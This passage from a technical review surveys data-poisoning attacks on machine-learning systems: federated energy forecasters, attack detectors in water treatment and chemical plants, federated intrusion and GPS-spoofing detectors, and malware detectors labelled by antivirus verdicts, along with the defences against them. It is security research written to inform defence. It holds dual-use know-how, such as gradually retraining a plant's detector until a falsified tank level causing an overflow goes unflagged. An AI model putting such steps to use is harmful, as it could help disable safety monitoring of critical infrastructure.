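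*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sophisticated attacker. The team used half-hourly meter readings from 20 Australian homes, recorded between 2010 and 2013. The homes trained forecasters in pairs, sharing model parameters instead of readings. The attacker controlled one home in each pair and altered the past energy readings used as model inputs, either with random noise or with changes from a neural network trained to increase the error of a stand-in forecaster.

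The table shows the root mean squared error of the forecasts for the honest homes (lower is better) when the attacker used the trained network at full strength.

| Defence | Load | Solar output | Load minus solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.1157 | 0.0679 | 0.1034 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.1685 | 0.1571 | 0.1312 |
| Groups of five homes instead of two | 0.1169 | 0.0919 | 0.1130 |
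| Less weight for models with large validation errors | 0.1200 | 0.0695 | 0.1073 |
| Retraining on each home's own data | 0.1027 | 0.0666 | 0.0900 |
| All three | 0.0961 | 0.0687 | 0.0849 |

Retraining seems to do more than undo the attack, but part of its advantage probably comes from fitting the model to one home, which would help even without an attack. It also requires clean readings from that home. Weighting by validation error is closer to the screening methods above and has a similar weakness, since against random noise it reduced the load error only from 0.1386 to 0.1349.

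Sievers and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by the time of day, altering only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. During those hours, the error of the solar forecasts rose by up to 48%. When the attacker used random noise, weighting by validation error slightly increased the error of the forecasts for load minus solar, from 0.0871 with no defence to 0.0912. *TimeGuard*, a conference paper on backdoors in forecasting, examines thirteen common defences and finds that they often fail on this kind of data. Its own method checks each measured quantity separately and trains first on a pool of examples that appear reliable, gradually updating that pool.

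An attacker could plausibly poison a forecast by hacking a home meter, but would not typically control half the participants. The team chose such small groups as a stress test. The alterations were also large, reaching 0.9 on the normalised scale of the readings. The load forecast was normally off by about 0.12, apparently on the same scale. An operator who plotted the altered readings would probably notice them, and the attacker did not have to get past any check on the readings themselves.

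## Attack detectors in a water treatment plant

Industrial plants train models to detect attacks, and poisoning a detector can hide a later attack on the plant. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, describe their work as the first to demonstrate this on neural-network detectors that keep learning while a plant runs. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended this work to more datasets and to a simulated chemical plant.

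A water treatment plant has sensors that measure levels, flows and water chemistry. Local computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. If an attacker makes the level sensor of a full tank report low water, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. An attack detector usually runs in the control room's part of the network, where it looks for readings that are inconsistent with each other.

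### How an autoencoder spots a false reading

Plants have many records of normal operation and few of attacks, so these detectors usually train on normal data alone. One such detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. In one version that Kravchik and colleagues describe, the network compresses 80 numbers (20 successive readings of four signals) into 53. To reconstruct the readings with little error, it has to learn regularities, such as a tank's level rising while its inlet valve is open. A false level reading breaks this pattern, so the network reconstructs it badly.

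Let x be the readings, scaled so that each signal normally lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and let x̂ be the reconstruction. At each moment k, the detector finds the signal j with the largest gap between the two. It raises an alarm if this largest gap stays above a threshold τ for a whole window of K time steps:

$$\min_{k\in\{t-K,\dots,t\}}\;\max_{j}\;\lvert \hat x_{k,j}-x_{k,j}\rvert \;>\;\tau$$

Suppose τ is 0.2 and the window covers three moments. Largest gaps of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24 set off the alarm, but 0.31, 0.05 and 0.24 don't. The rule prevents false alarms from brief spikes.

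### Why retraining opens the door

Pumps wear, filters clog and demand changes with the seasons, so normal readings drift away from those the detector learned. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two datasets recorded at the same testbed at different times. Drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless, but retraining on newer data solved the problem.

The plant retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, which keeps out crude forgeries but lets moderate ones through. In a hypothetical example, the detector predicts a level of 80 cm and tolerates an error of 10 cm, so a false report of 72 cm passes and enters the training data. The retrained detector may then predict something nearer 72 cm and accept 65 cm. After enough rounds, it accepts the 30 cm that the attacker needs to make the tank overflow. TRIM and SEVER have a similar weakness, since they also evaluate records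 using a model that the poison has already shifted.

Throughout the attack, the false readings must not set off the alarm, and the retrained detector must still accept genuine readings, because a burst of false alarms would alert the operators.

In the experiments, the attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. But the attacker can't alter traffic between the controller and the control room, so the controller and the detector receive the same false values. Kravchik and colleagues consider this attacker more realistic than one who can send different values to the controller and the detector.

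### Seven attacks on recorded water data

SWaT is a small but complete water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built for security research. Its public dataset records 51 sensor and actuator states every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. The researchers chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's level sensor and modelled only the three or four signals most closely involved.

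The researchers had no access to the plant and didn't know the true levels during the recorded attacks, so they applied the same falsifications to recordings of normal operation. One poisoning method moves the false signal directly towards the planned attack in steps as large as the detector will accept. The other uses the network's gradients to choose the steps.

The table shows how many poisoning samples the direct method needed. Each sample is a stretch of false signal long enough to follow the plant's normal cycle. The sequence length is the number of successive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together.

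| False report (sensor, SWaT attack number) | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rises slowly (LIT-101, 3) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Level falls slowly (LIT-301, 16) | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Level suddenly low (LIT-401, 31) | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| Level suddenly very high (LIT-301, 7) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Level suddenly very high (LIT-301, 32) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
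| Level suddenly high (LIT-101, 33) | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Level suddenly very low (LIT-101, 36) | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

The direct method succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings and the gradient method in 20. The slow fall, with a sequence length of 10 or more, was the only attack for which both methods failed. At the looser threshold of 0.2, even that attack needed no more than two samples.

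The number of samples matters because the detector retrained after each one. If a plant retrained weekly and the attacker added one sample each time, 39 samples would take nine months. Kravchik and colleagues consider very long campaigns impractical because ordinary drift would undo the poison and a human operator might notice it. In many of their tests on artificial signals, the poison had to be several times larger than the original training set.

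The later study used two more water datasets, one from a simulated distribution network and the other from WADI, a physical distribution testbed. Each poisoning method failed in one of the eight settings, a different one for each method.

An attacker who knows less about the detector does worse. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues used poison designed for an autoencoder against a convolutional network, and all 70 attempts failed. The poison still reduced the convolutional network's error on the planned attack about as much as the autoencoder's. Keeping the detector's design secret may therefore do more to delay an attacker than to stop one.

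### When the plant reacts to the poison

A recording is a seriously limited test because nothing in it responds to the false readings. In a real plant, the controller opens or closes valves in response to a false level reading, which changes other signals that the detector also receives.

Kravchik and colleagues studied poisoning on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 control loops. The attacker falsifies one flow sensor to force a shutdown, preferably in a different part of the plant and after the false readings have ended. Poisoning succeeded for all four attacks the team designed.

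| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoning samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator.

Poisoning the detector successfully took much more preparation in the simulated plant than on recorded data. Poison calculated without allowing for the controllers' response set off the alarm. The poison could also shut the plant down too early, and the same attack might succeed or fail depending on when it began. The team had to train two extra models on data from many simulated attacks, one to predict how the other signals would respond and one to predict shutdowns. Someone attacking a real plant would need a similarly good simulation of it. The gradient method was too unstable to use here.

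The attack was also easier for the detector to miss than it would be in live operation, because the team ran the poisoning and the attack in the simulator first and gave the detector the recorded signals afterwards. No operator was watching, and the detector could not interrupt the attack.

These experiments used recordings from the physical testbeds SWaT and WADI, not the testbeds themselves. The researchers decided against poisoning a live testbed because they needed hundreds or thousands of runs, and the attacks could cause overflows, overheating or high pressure. Their results therefore come from recorded data and a reacting simulation, not from a running testbed or a working plant.

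### Making the detector harder to move

Both studies found that lowering the alarm threshold was an effective defence. The default of 0.2 is a fifth of a signal's normal range, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to avoid triggering an alarm. Lowering the threshold increased the number of samples the attacker needed, and below a certain point the attack became impossible. On the SWaT recordings, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Those recordings cover only days, though, and a plant that drifts over months would probably need a higher threshold.

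Longer sequences also helped, as the table of SWaT attacks shows, and only slightly reduced ordinary detection performance. The F1 score fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.828 for sequences of 30. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The team then ran two detectors side by side, one with a sequence length of 2 and the other of 22, so that either could raise the alarm. To hide a falsification equal to half the signal's normal range, the attacker needed eight samples against the short detector alone, five against the long one alone and 62 against the pair. The attacker knew about both detectors, so the test was fairly demanding, but it used only artificial signals.

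Setting a separate threshold for each sensor may give a better balance between limiting damage and avoiding false alarms. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) treats the choice as a game in which the defender sets the thresholds and a stealthy attacker then responds. The method substantially reduced the damage from such attacks with no appreciable increase in false alarms. However, it was designed to counter evasion and assumes that nobody has tampered with the detector's training data.

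Attackers can also poison a threshold learned from data. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) studies a detector that compares the electricity meters of 200 houses. When some meters reported too little consumption during training, the upper and lower alarm limits both moved outwards, leaving more room for later fraud to go undetected. The researchers fitted the limits with either Huber loss, under which the influence of an extreme value levels off, or Cauchy loss, under which it eventually shrinks. With both scale settings at 1, a point 10 units from the fitted limit has an influence of 1 under Huber loss and about 0.1 under Cauchy loss.

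Their analysis favours Huber loss against weak poisoning and Cauchy loss against strong poisoning. They report that the method reduced the impact of undetected attacks. They simulated the attacks on recorded meter data. In *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, the same researchers warn that some robust methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when there is no poisoning.

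### Attack records filed as normal

Poisoned data can also reach a detector that never retrains on live data. A month of archived readings used for training may include an attack that nobody labelled, or somebody may alter the archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on SWaT recordings after adding attack records to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts between 1% and 10% of the size of the clean set. In separate runs, adding random noise to genuine records did little harm.

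| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training data | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 time steps | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error at one moment | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
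| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after keeping only the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours did worst. If the training data contains even a few records of an attack, a repeat of that attack has close neighbours and looks normal. Adding 1% attack records cut the local outlier factor's F1 to about 0.40. PCA summarises all the data together, so a small group of records has less influence on it.

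The random split of the data probably exaggerated the damage to neighbour-based detectors. SWaT has a record for every second, so the training set could contain a near-copy of an attack record in the test set, taken one second earlier. However, an attacker who wanted to hide one particular attack would try to create this situation.

PCA's stability doesn't show that it would withstand a skilled attacker, because Ozbek and colleagues didn't optimise their poison against any detector. They also cite a 2009 study in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors. Even with clean training data, PCA missed 31% of attack records, compared with 20% for the autoencoder.

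A small test in the study also showed that preparing for one kind of simulated poison gave little protection against another, as with image triggers. The team chose the final settings of both autoencoders partly by how well they performed after training on data with 10% added attack records, selected for being close to the average normal reading. The sequence autoencoder coped fairly well with up to 5% of such records, but its F1 fell to 0.44 when the team added 1% of randomly chosen attack records.

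Adversarial training in its original sense has also been applied to plant data. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes training detectors on altered versions of SWaT attack records. These detectors learn from labelled attacks, so the method depends on someone having already recognised the attacks.

### Checks that don't learn from the readings

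Retraining can't change the laws of physics. For a tank with straight sides and a base of area A, the level h has to follow the flows in and out:

$$A\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta t}=q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}$$

In one of the SWaT attacks, the reported water level in a tank rises by 1 mm every second. If the tank's base had an area of 1.5 square metres (an invented figure), this would require a net inflow of 1.5 litres a second. If the flow meters show equal inflow and outflow, at least one of the readings is wrong, no matter how often the attacker has repeated the false one.

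The check is much weaker against a slow change, because flow meters have errors. Suppose 2,400 litres an hour flow into the tank and the meter reads 1% too high. The level calculated from the flows then rises above the true level by 16 mm an hour, or 38 cm a day. Engineers have to allow for such errors, so a false level that changes by only a few millimetres a day would stay within the allowance.

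An attacker who also controls the flow meters can make the readings consistent with each other. Kravchik and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attackers evaded a neural detector and a set of additional rule checks at once on two public datasets. Physical checks also require equations for the process, which are simple for a tank but were not available for the simulated chemical plant.

Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) offer a statistical check for plants that a linear model with random noise can describe. It tests whether the plant's current state is close to a weighted average of its most recent states, and it has a mathematical guarantee on false alarms. It looks for false data during operation and does not protect training data. A false reading that moved slowly enough would presumably stay close to its recent average and pass the check.

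Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors guard against faults, but an attacker can tamper with all of them because they usually share a location, a supplier and a level of protection. A more useful backup than a second water-level sensor would work on a different principle and have its own wiring, such as a float switch that cuts off the inflow at a fixed height without going through the controller.

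A plant can also keep the detector it trained just after engineers calibrated the sensors, as a baseline that later poisoned data can't affect. This baseline will eventually raise too many false alarms to serve as the main detector, which is why plants retrain, but engineers can still use it to see how much later detectors have changed. They give the baseline and a later detector the same stored readings and compare the reconstructions.

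They can then limit how far each retraining moves the expected level. If the limit is 1 cm per monthly retraining, an attacker who needs a shift of 50 cm has to keep going for more than four years. This only slows the attacker down, so the plant also needs a limit on the total distance from the baseline, which engineers reset after checking the sensors by hand. The autoencoder in the SWaT experiments had a crude total limit, because its output always stayed between −1 and 1. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept anything within that range, so a useful limit has to be much tighter.

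The last check is to run each retrained detector on stored attacks before it goes into service, and to reject it if it misses any that the previous one caught. The results of Ozbek and colleagues suggest that this would expose careless or broad poisoning, since a fall in F1 from 0.88 to 0.40 would be easy to notice. Poison of the kind that Kravchik's team designed is harder to catch because it is designed to hide one planned attack and leave everything else unchanged. To catch it, the stored set would have to include something close to that attack, so engineers should add falsifications of every critical sensor, in both directions and at several speeds, to the attacks the plant has recorded.

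## Factories and field units that train one shared model

A water plant can at least examine the readings on which it retrains its detector. In federated learning, several owners train one model together without showing each other their data. Factories might do this because each has recorded only a few kinds of attack, and allied forces because they can't exchange recordings. The Australian homes that shared forecasting models did it on a very small scale. Training runs in rounds:

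1. A server sends the current model to the sites.
2. Each site trains the model for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each site sends back an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and adds the result to the model.

The server never receives the training records, so it can't run the filters described earlier. It has to check the updates instead, each a list of thousands or millions of numbers. A malicious site can poison its own data and train as usual. It can also write arbitrary numbers into the update, which researchers call model poisoning. This gives the attacker more freedom but requires control of the site's training software.

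### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose the model has one parameter, and five sites send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.0. The mean is 2.6, well above what four of the five sent. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single site can force any average it wants if it knows the other updates. Here the other four add up to 4.0, so an attacker who wants an average of −3 sends −19. Fixed weights don't help, because the attacker can allow for them. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything at all.)

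Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two replacements that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that the sites sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean removes a share β of the values from each end and averages the rest:

$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x\in U_k}x$$

Here m is the number of sites and U_k is the set of values left for parameter k.

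Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, chooses one complete update. The server first assumes a number f of malicious sites among the n taking part. For each update Vᵢ it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest}(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

It then uses the update with the lowest score. The score counts only the distances to near neighbours, which blocks an attack by two participants working together. If it counted every distance, one attacker could send an extreme update that pulled the centre of the group away, and a second could send exactly that new centre and have it selected.

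| Rule | Calculation for the five updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All five averaged | 2.6 |
| Median | Middle of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 averaged | 1.03 |
| Krum, f = 1 | Each 1.0 scores 0.01, and 9.0 scores 126.41 | 1.0 |

A variant called multi-Krum selects several updates in this way and averages them, so that less honest work goes to waste.

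### Honest sites with unusual data

Now suppose nobody is lying, and the 9.0 comes from the only plant that has suffered a certain kind of attack. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would still ignore that plant, because its numbers are the same as the saboteur's.

The problem can get worse with more parameters. If five plants have each recorded a different attack, and learning each attack means raising a different parameter by 1, every parameter receives one 1 and four 0s. The mean raises all five parameters by 0.2. The median raises none, so the shared model learns none of the attacks. Krum selects one plant's update, so the model learns only one.

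Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, measured how often this happens. They divided public industrial network traffic unevenly among ten simulated oilfield sites, so that attacks made up between 14% and 95% of a site's records. The shared model sorted traffic into normal and 14 kinds of attack. With no attacker present, multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites and 40.7% from the least typical third. Much of the benefit of sharing comes from those unusual sites. A model trained at one site alone recognised 73% of the records of one rare attack, while the shared model, with plain averaging, recognised all of them.

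Differences between honest sites also make it easier for an attacker to mislead the shared model. *Fall of Empires* (2019) has an example in which three honest sites send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, while the honest average is +0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most sites are honest. If the honest sites had sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the same two attackers could only have pulled the median down to 0.9.

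*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that when sites hold different data, the share of malicious sites that any method can withstand falls below the usual limit of one half. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes one remedy, bucketing, in which the server averages the updates in small random groups before it applies the median or Krum. The group averages resemble each other more than the individual updates do, but one attacker spoils the average of its whole group. With six sites in pairs, two attackers can spoil two of the three averages.

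### The case for simple defences

Studies of availability poisoning in federated learning had commonly assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for production systems. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which uses federated learning to train its phone keyboard, Gboard, and DARPA helped to fund the study.

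Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker who wanted to control a quarter of them would have to buy or break into 250 million phones and stay undetected. The team therefore thinks an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of phones, or rewrite the updates from at most 0.01%. It also assumes that the server draws a small sample of phones for each round, and that the operator has already solved the problem of fake accounts.

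Production data is proprietary, so the experiments divided three public datasets among 1,000 to 34,000 simulated participants. Even with plain averaging, the models stayed fairly accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% rewrote their updates. On a set of shopping records, the same two attacks reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% and 76.4%, respectively.

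The paper calls plain averaging highly robust, but a loss of nine points on the shopping records is not small. The CIFAR-10 test had 1,000 participants, and 0.01% of them is a tenth of a participant, which is hard to interpret. For a third dataset, of handwritten characters, the loss from rewritten updates is ten points in the introduction but about two in a later section.

The results for simple defences are firmer. The cheapest is norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a limit τ:

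$$\nabla \;\leftarrow\; \nabla\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\nabla\rVert}\right)$$

Norm-bounding, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss to about one point or less in the realistic range, and in most settings they did so even with 1% of participants compromised. When 0.1% of participants rewrote their updates for 5,000 rounds, there was no loss with multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and a loss of less than five points with norm-bounding. Limiting how many records each participant could contribute was also effective against poisoned data.

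Some of the rules reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, and multi-Krum reached 86.2%, but the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum keeps only one participant's update in each round, which wastes most of the data.

Much of the robustness comes from sampling only a few participants in each round. For the handwritten characters, the server drew 50 of 34,000 participants per round. If 0.01% are compromised, one of them takes part in about one round in 200, and the rounds without compromised participants repair the damage.

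### Groups with few members

A group of factories is too small for an attacker to go unnoticed among the other members. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat organisations as a separate case, in which 2 to 100 members all take part in every round. The last column below is an invented example.

| | Phones | Organisations | Five plants, one compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 | 5 |
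| Members in each round | A small sample | All | All |
| What the attacker controls | Data on up to 0.1% of phones, or updates from up to 0.01% | Some of the users who supply data to the members | 20% of the updates |

The team rules out rewritten updates for organisations because members sign contracts, professionals maintain their software, and an intruder would have to stay inside a bank or hospital throughout training. It tested only poisoned data from users. Its example has 50 organisations and 50 malicious users, either one in each organisation or all in the same one. Data poisoning had no effect in either arrangement, even with plain averaging.

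The dilution half of this argument holds for a large plant where one sensor in 50 is false, because the plant's honest data outweighs it, but not for a plant whose whole archive is poisoned, since that plant is 2% of a group of 50 but 20% of a group of five. The contract half is weaker still, because one breach at a shared software supplier could reach several factories. Contracts also don't deter a hostile state, which may capture a coalition's field equipment with the training software on it, so a coalition has reason to plan for 20% of its members being malicious.

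The mathematics is also less kind to small groups. Krum's guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so a coalition needs five members to withstand one traitor and seven to withstand two. With four members, Krum guarantees nothing. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly adapted Krum that needs only an honest majority. The squared distance between its choice and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average, where

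$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

The worst-case bound κ is 6.06 with one attacker among 100 members, 8 with one among five, and 18 with two among five. The bound depends on the attackers' share of the group, and in a group of five a single attacker already makes up 20%.

More data at each site helps as well as more sites. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a well-behaved class of problems in which all sites draw records from the same source, no method can bring the error below the order of

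$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\left(p+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where r is the number of records per site, m is the number of sites and p is the malicious share. If p stays at 20%, adding sites shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Collecting more records at each site shrinks both, because honest updates then lie closer together and leave the attacker less room.

Shejwalkar's conclusions also apply only to availability poisoning. According to the paper, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a shared model despite advanced defences.

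### An intrusion detector for ten oilfield sites

Aljumaily and colleagues tested groups of ten sites with two or three malicious, a share that a small group might face. Sending unencrypted updates also exposed information about the sites. Whoever ran the server could largely work out which attacks each site had experienced, with a correlation of 0.81 between the estimated and true mix. Operators might want to encrypt the updates for that reason, but median and Krum work only if the server can read them.

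In the team's protocol, PVBRF-ID, each site splits its update into two parts that look random on their own and sends them to two servers run by different organisations. Together the servers check whether the update passes two tests, and later add up all accepted updates. The servers compute a reference update from 1,500 records known to be clean. A site's update passes if it is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and its direction isn't too different. An optional step, clipping, then shortens accepted updates to the reference's length.

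Except in the last column, the table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the 15 classes. The adaptive attackers know PVBRF-ID's limits and stay just inside them.

| Rule | No attack | Two sites send reversed, enlarged updates | Two adaptive attackers | Three adaptive attackers | Backdoor success, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 | 5.4% |
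| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 40.1% |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 | 99.3% |

At these shares, plain averaging fails completely, the opposite of Shejwalkar's result for phones. Multi-Krum looks best against the adaptive attackers, but they had prepared for PVBRF-ID, not multi-Krum. An attacker who prepares for Krum can do much better. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one attacker among ten participants got Krum to select its update in 26 of 40 rounds.

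However, PVBRF-ID accepted the malicious updates in the backdoor attack because they were small and pointed in much the same direction as the reference. Multi-Krum's 40.1% is an average over ten runs, five in which the backdoor worked every time and five in which it almost never worked. Only the trimmed mean stopped the backdoor fairly reliably.

When the team lowered the length limit from 3.5 to 1.5 times the reference, the servers rejected 43.5% of honest updates instead of 0.9%, mostly from unusual sites. The choice of reference mattered more. When the servers used the previous round's combined update as the reference, two adaptive attackers gradually took control of it, and macro-F1 fell to 0.012. The reference computed from clean records prevented this.

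### A GPS-spoofing detector for ten drones

Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, simulated ten drones that train a shared detector of counterfeit GPS signals. Two of the drones planted a backdoor, so that the detector would accept a counterfeit signal if one of the signal's measurements had a value typical of genuine signals (the trigger). The detector was poor even without the attack. It was right 71% of the time and accepted 63.7% of counterfeits with the trigger.

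With plain averaging, the attack raised that figure to 87.8%. It reached 71.5% with the trimmed mean, 70.1% with the median, 67.0% with Krum and 64.3% with multi-Krum. The worst result, 94.0%, came when the server gave more weight to drones reporting high accuracy and the two attackers reported 99%. The server can't verify these reports because it never sees the drones' data.

Multi-Krum's good result depended on guessing the number of attackers correctly, and in a group of ten, one more than expected can undo the defence. The team set it for two attackers and then varied the true number. The backdoor gained 0.6 percentage points over the honest detector with two attackers, 16.1 with three and 28.4 with four.

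Jedrzejczak's own method simulates the trigger. The server takes counterfeit signals from a clean reference set, replaces one measurement at a time with a value typical of genuine signals, and tests every submitted model on the altered signals. It reduces the influence of any model that misses far more of these counterfeits than the others do, then takes the median. When all drones had similar data, the method identified the attackers in every round, wrongly flagged an honest drone in 0.3% of cases, and held the backdoor's gain to about one point or less with up to four attackers. However, the simulated triggers used the same replacement value as the real one, so they matched the attack very closely.

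Most of this advantage disappeared when the team gave the drones uneven data, with shares of counterfeit signals ranging from 12% to 72%. The honest drones' models then differed so much that the attackers' models no longer stood out, and the server flagged neither attacker in any round. The backdoor gained 10.0 points, almost as much as the 10.5 it gained with the median alone. Data from ten real drones on different routes would probably be at least as uneven.

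### Equipment and identity

None of these tests of aggregation used deployed equipment. The oilfield sites were portions of a public dataset, and all ten drones shared recordings from a single receiver. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) came closest to real hardware, with three Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers, in a system of 100 simulated participants that learned to classify pictures. Its defence, remote attestation, makes each device prove that nobody has tampered with its training program. This addresses rewritten updates, which Shejwalkar's team thought contracts and professional maintenance would prevent. It would presumably not detect false sensor readings used to train an untampered program.

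Every rule for combining updates also depends on the server knowing who is sending them. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) reports that an attacker could force a drone off the network and take its place undetected if the server checked only one credential. In a group of five, one impostor would send a fifth of the updates, so the group needs stronger identity checks before the choice between median and Krum matters much.

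## Malware detectors that learn from antivirus verdicts

Many malware detectors learn from files that anyone can upload to a public website, whereas a federated group can at least check who is sending each update. Security companies increasingly use machine learning to recognise malware, and some protect the networks of governments and industry. Kaspersky Lab (2015), for instance, lists governments and critical infrastructure among those it protects.

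### How a verdict becomes a label

A learned detector needs many thousands of programs labelled "malicious" or "harmless". *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, far too many for people to examine. Developers therefore often use the verdicts of antivirus products as labels.

1. Somebody uploads a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with more than 70 antivirus products.
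2. A dataset builder downloads the file and the scan results.
3. The builder labels the file "malicious" if enough products flagged it. Thresholds of about 10 or 20 are common.
4. A developer trains a detector on the labelled files.

EMBER, a public dataset on which researchers have trained several well-known detectors, takes its labels from VirusTotal.

Antivirus products still rely heavily on signatures, which are recognisable fragments of known malware, whereas a learned detector uses features of the whole file. A slight alteration to a file can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while hardly changing those features. If the altered file enters the training set with its false label, the detector tends to learn that label for the original program too.

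In most of the image experiments described earlier, the testers edited the training set and chose the labels themselves. An attacker targeting these malware detectors only has to upload files, which the victim's own procedure then mislabels. Checking the labels against antivirus verdicts does not reveal the errors, because the labels came from those verdicts.

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) got antivirus products to flag harmless Android apps, then trained detectors on a dataset of 40,000 samples that included them. Poisoning 0.015% of the training data was enough to make a detector flag a chosen harmless app. But the method relied on a part of the app that common detectors ignore, and it could not make malware pass as harmless.

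### Sixty targets and 13 antivirus products

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a broader attack on Windows detectors. An attacker can make malware pass as harmless or get a harmless program flagged, without any knowledge of the detector. The attack is a form of targeted poisoning that uses no trigger, unlike the backdoors other researchers have planted in malware and network-traffic models.

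The team collected 241,070 programs, about half of them malware, and used 70% for training. It chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, all of which the clean detectors classified correctly. For each target, it made 5 to 100 altered copies, each slightly different, and added them to the training set with the labels that antivirus products gave them. It then retrained eight detectors and tested them on the original targets.

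The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus products combined, including Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. With the combined labels, a file counted as harmless only if none of the 13 products flagged it.

| Copies per target | Share of training data, one target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Attack success, Defender labels | Attack success, labels from 13 products |
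|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
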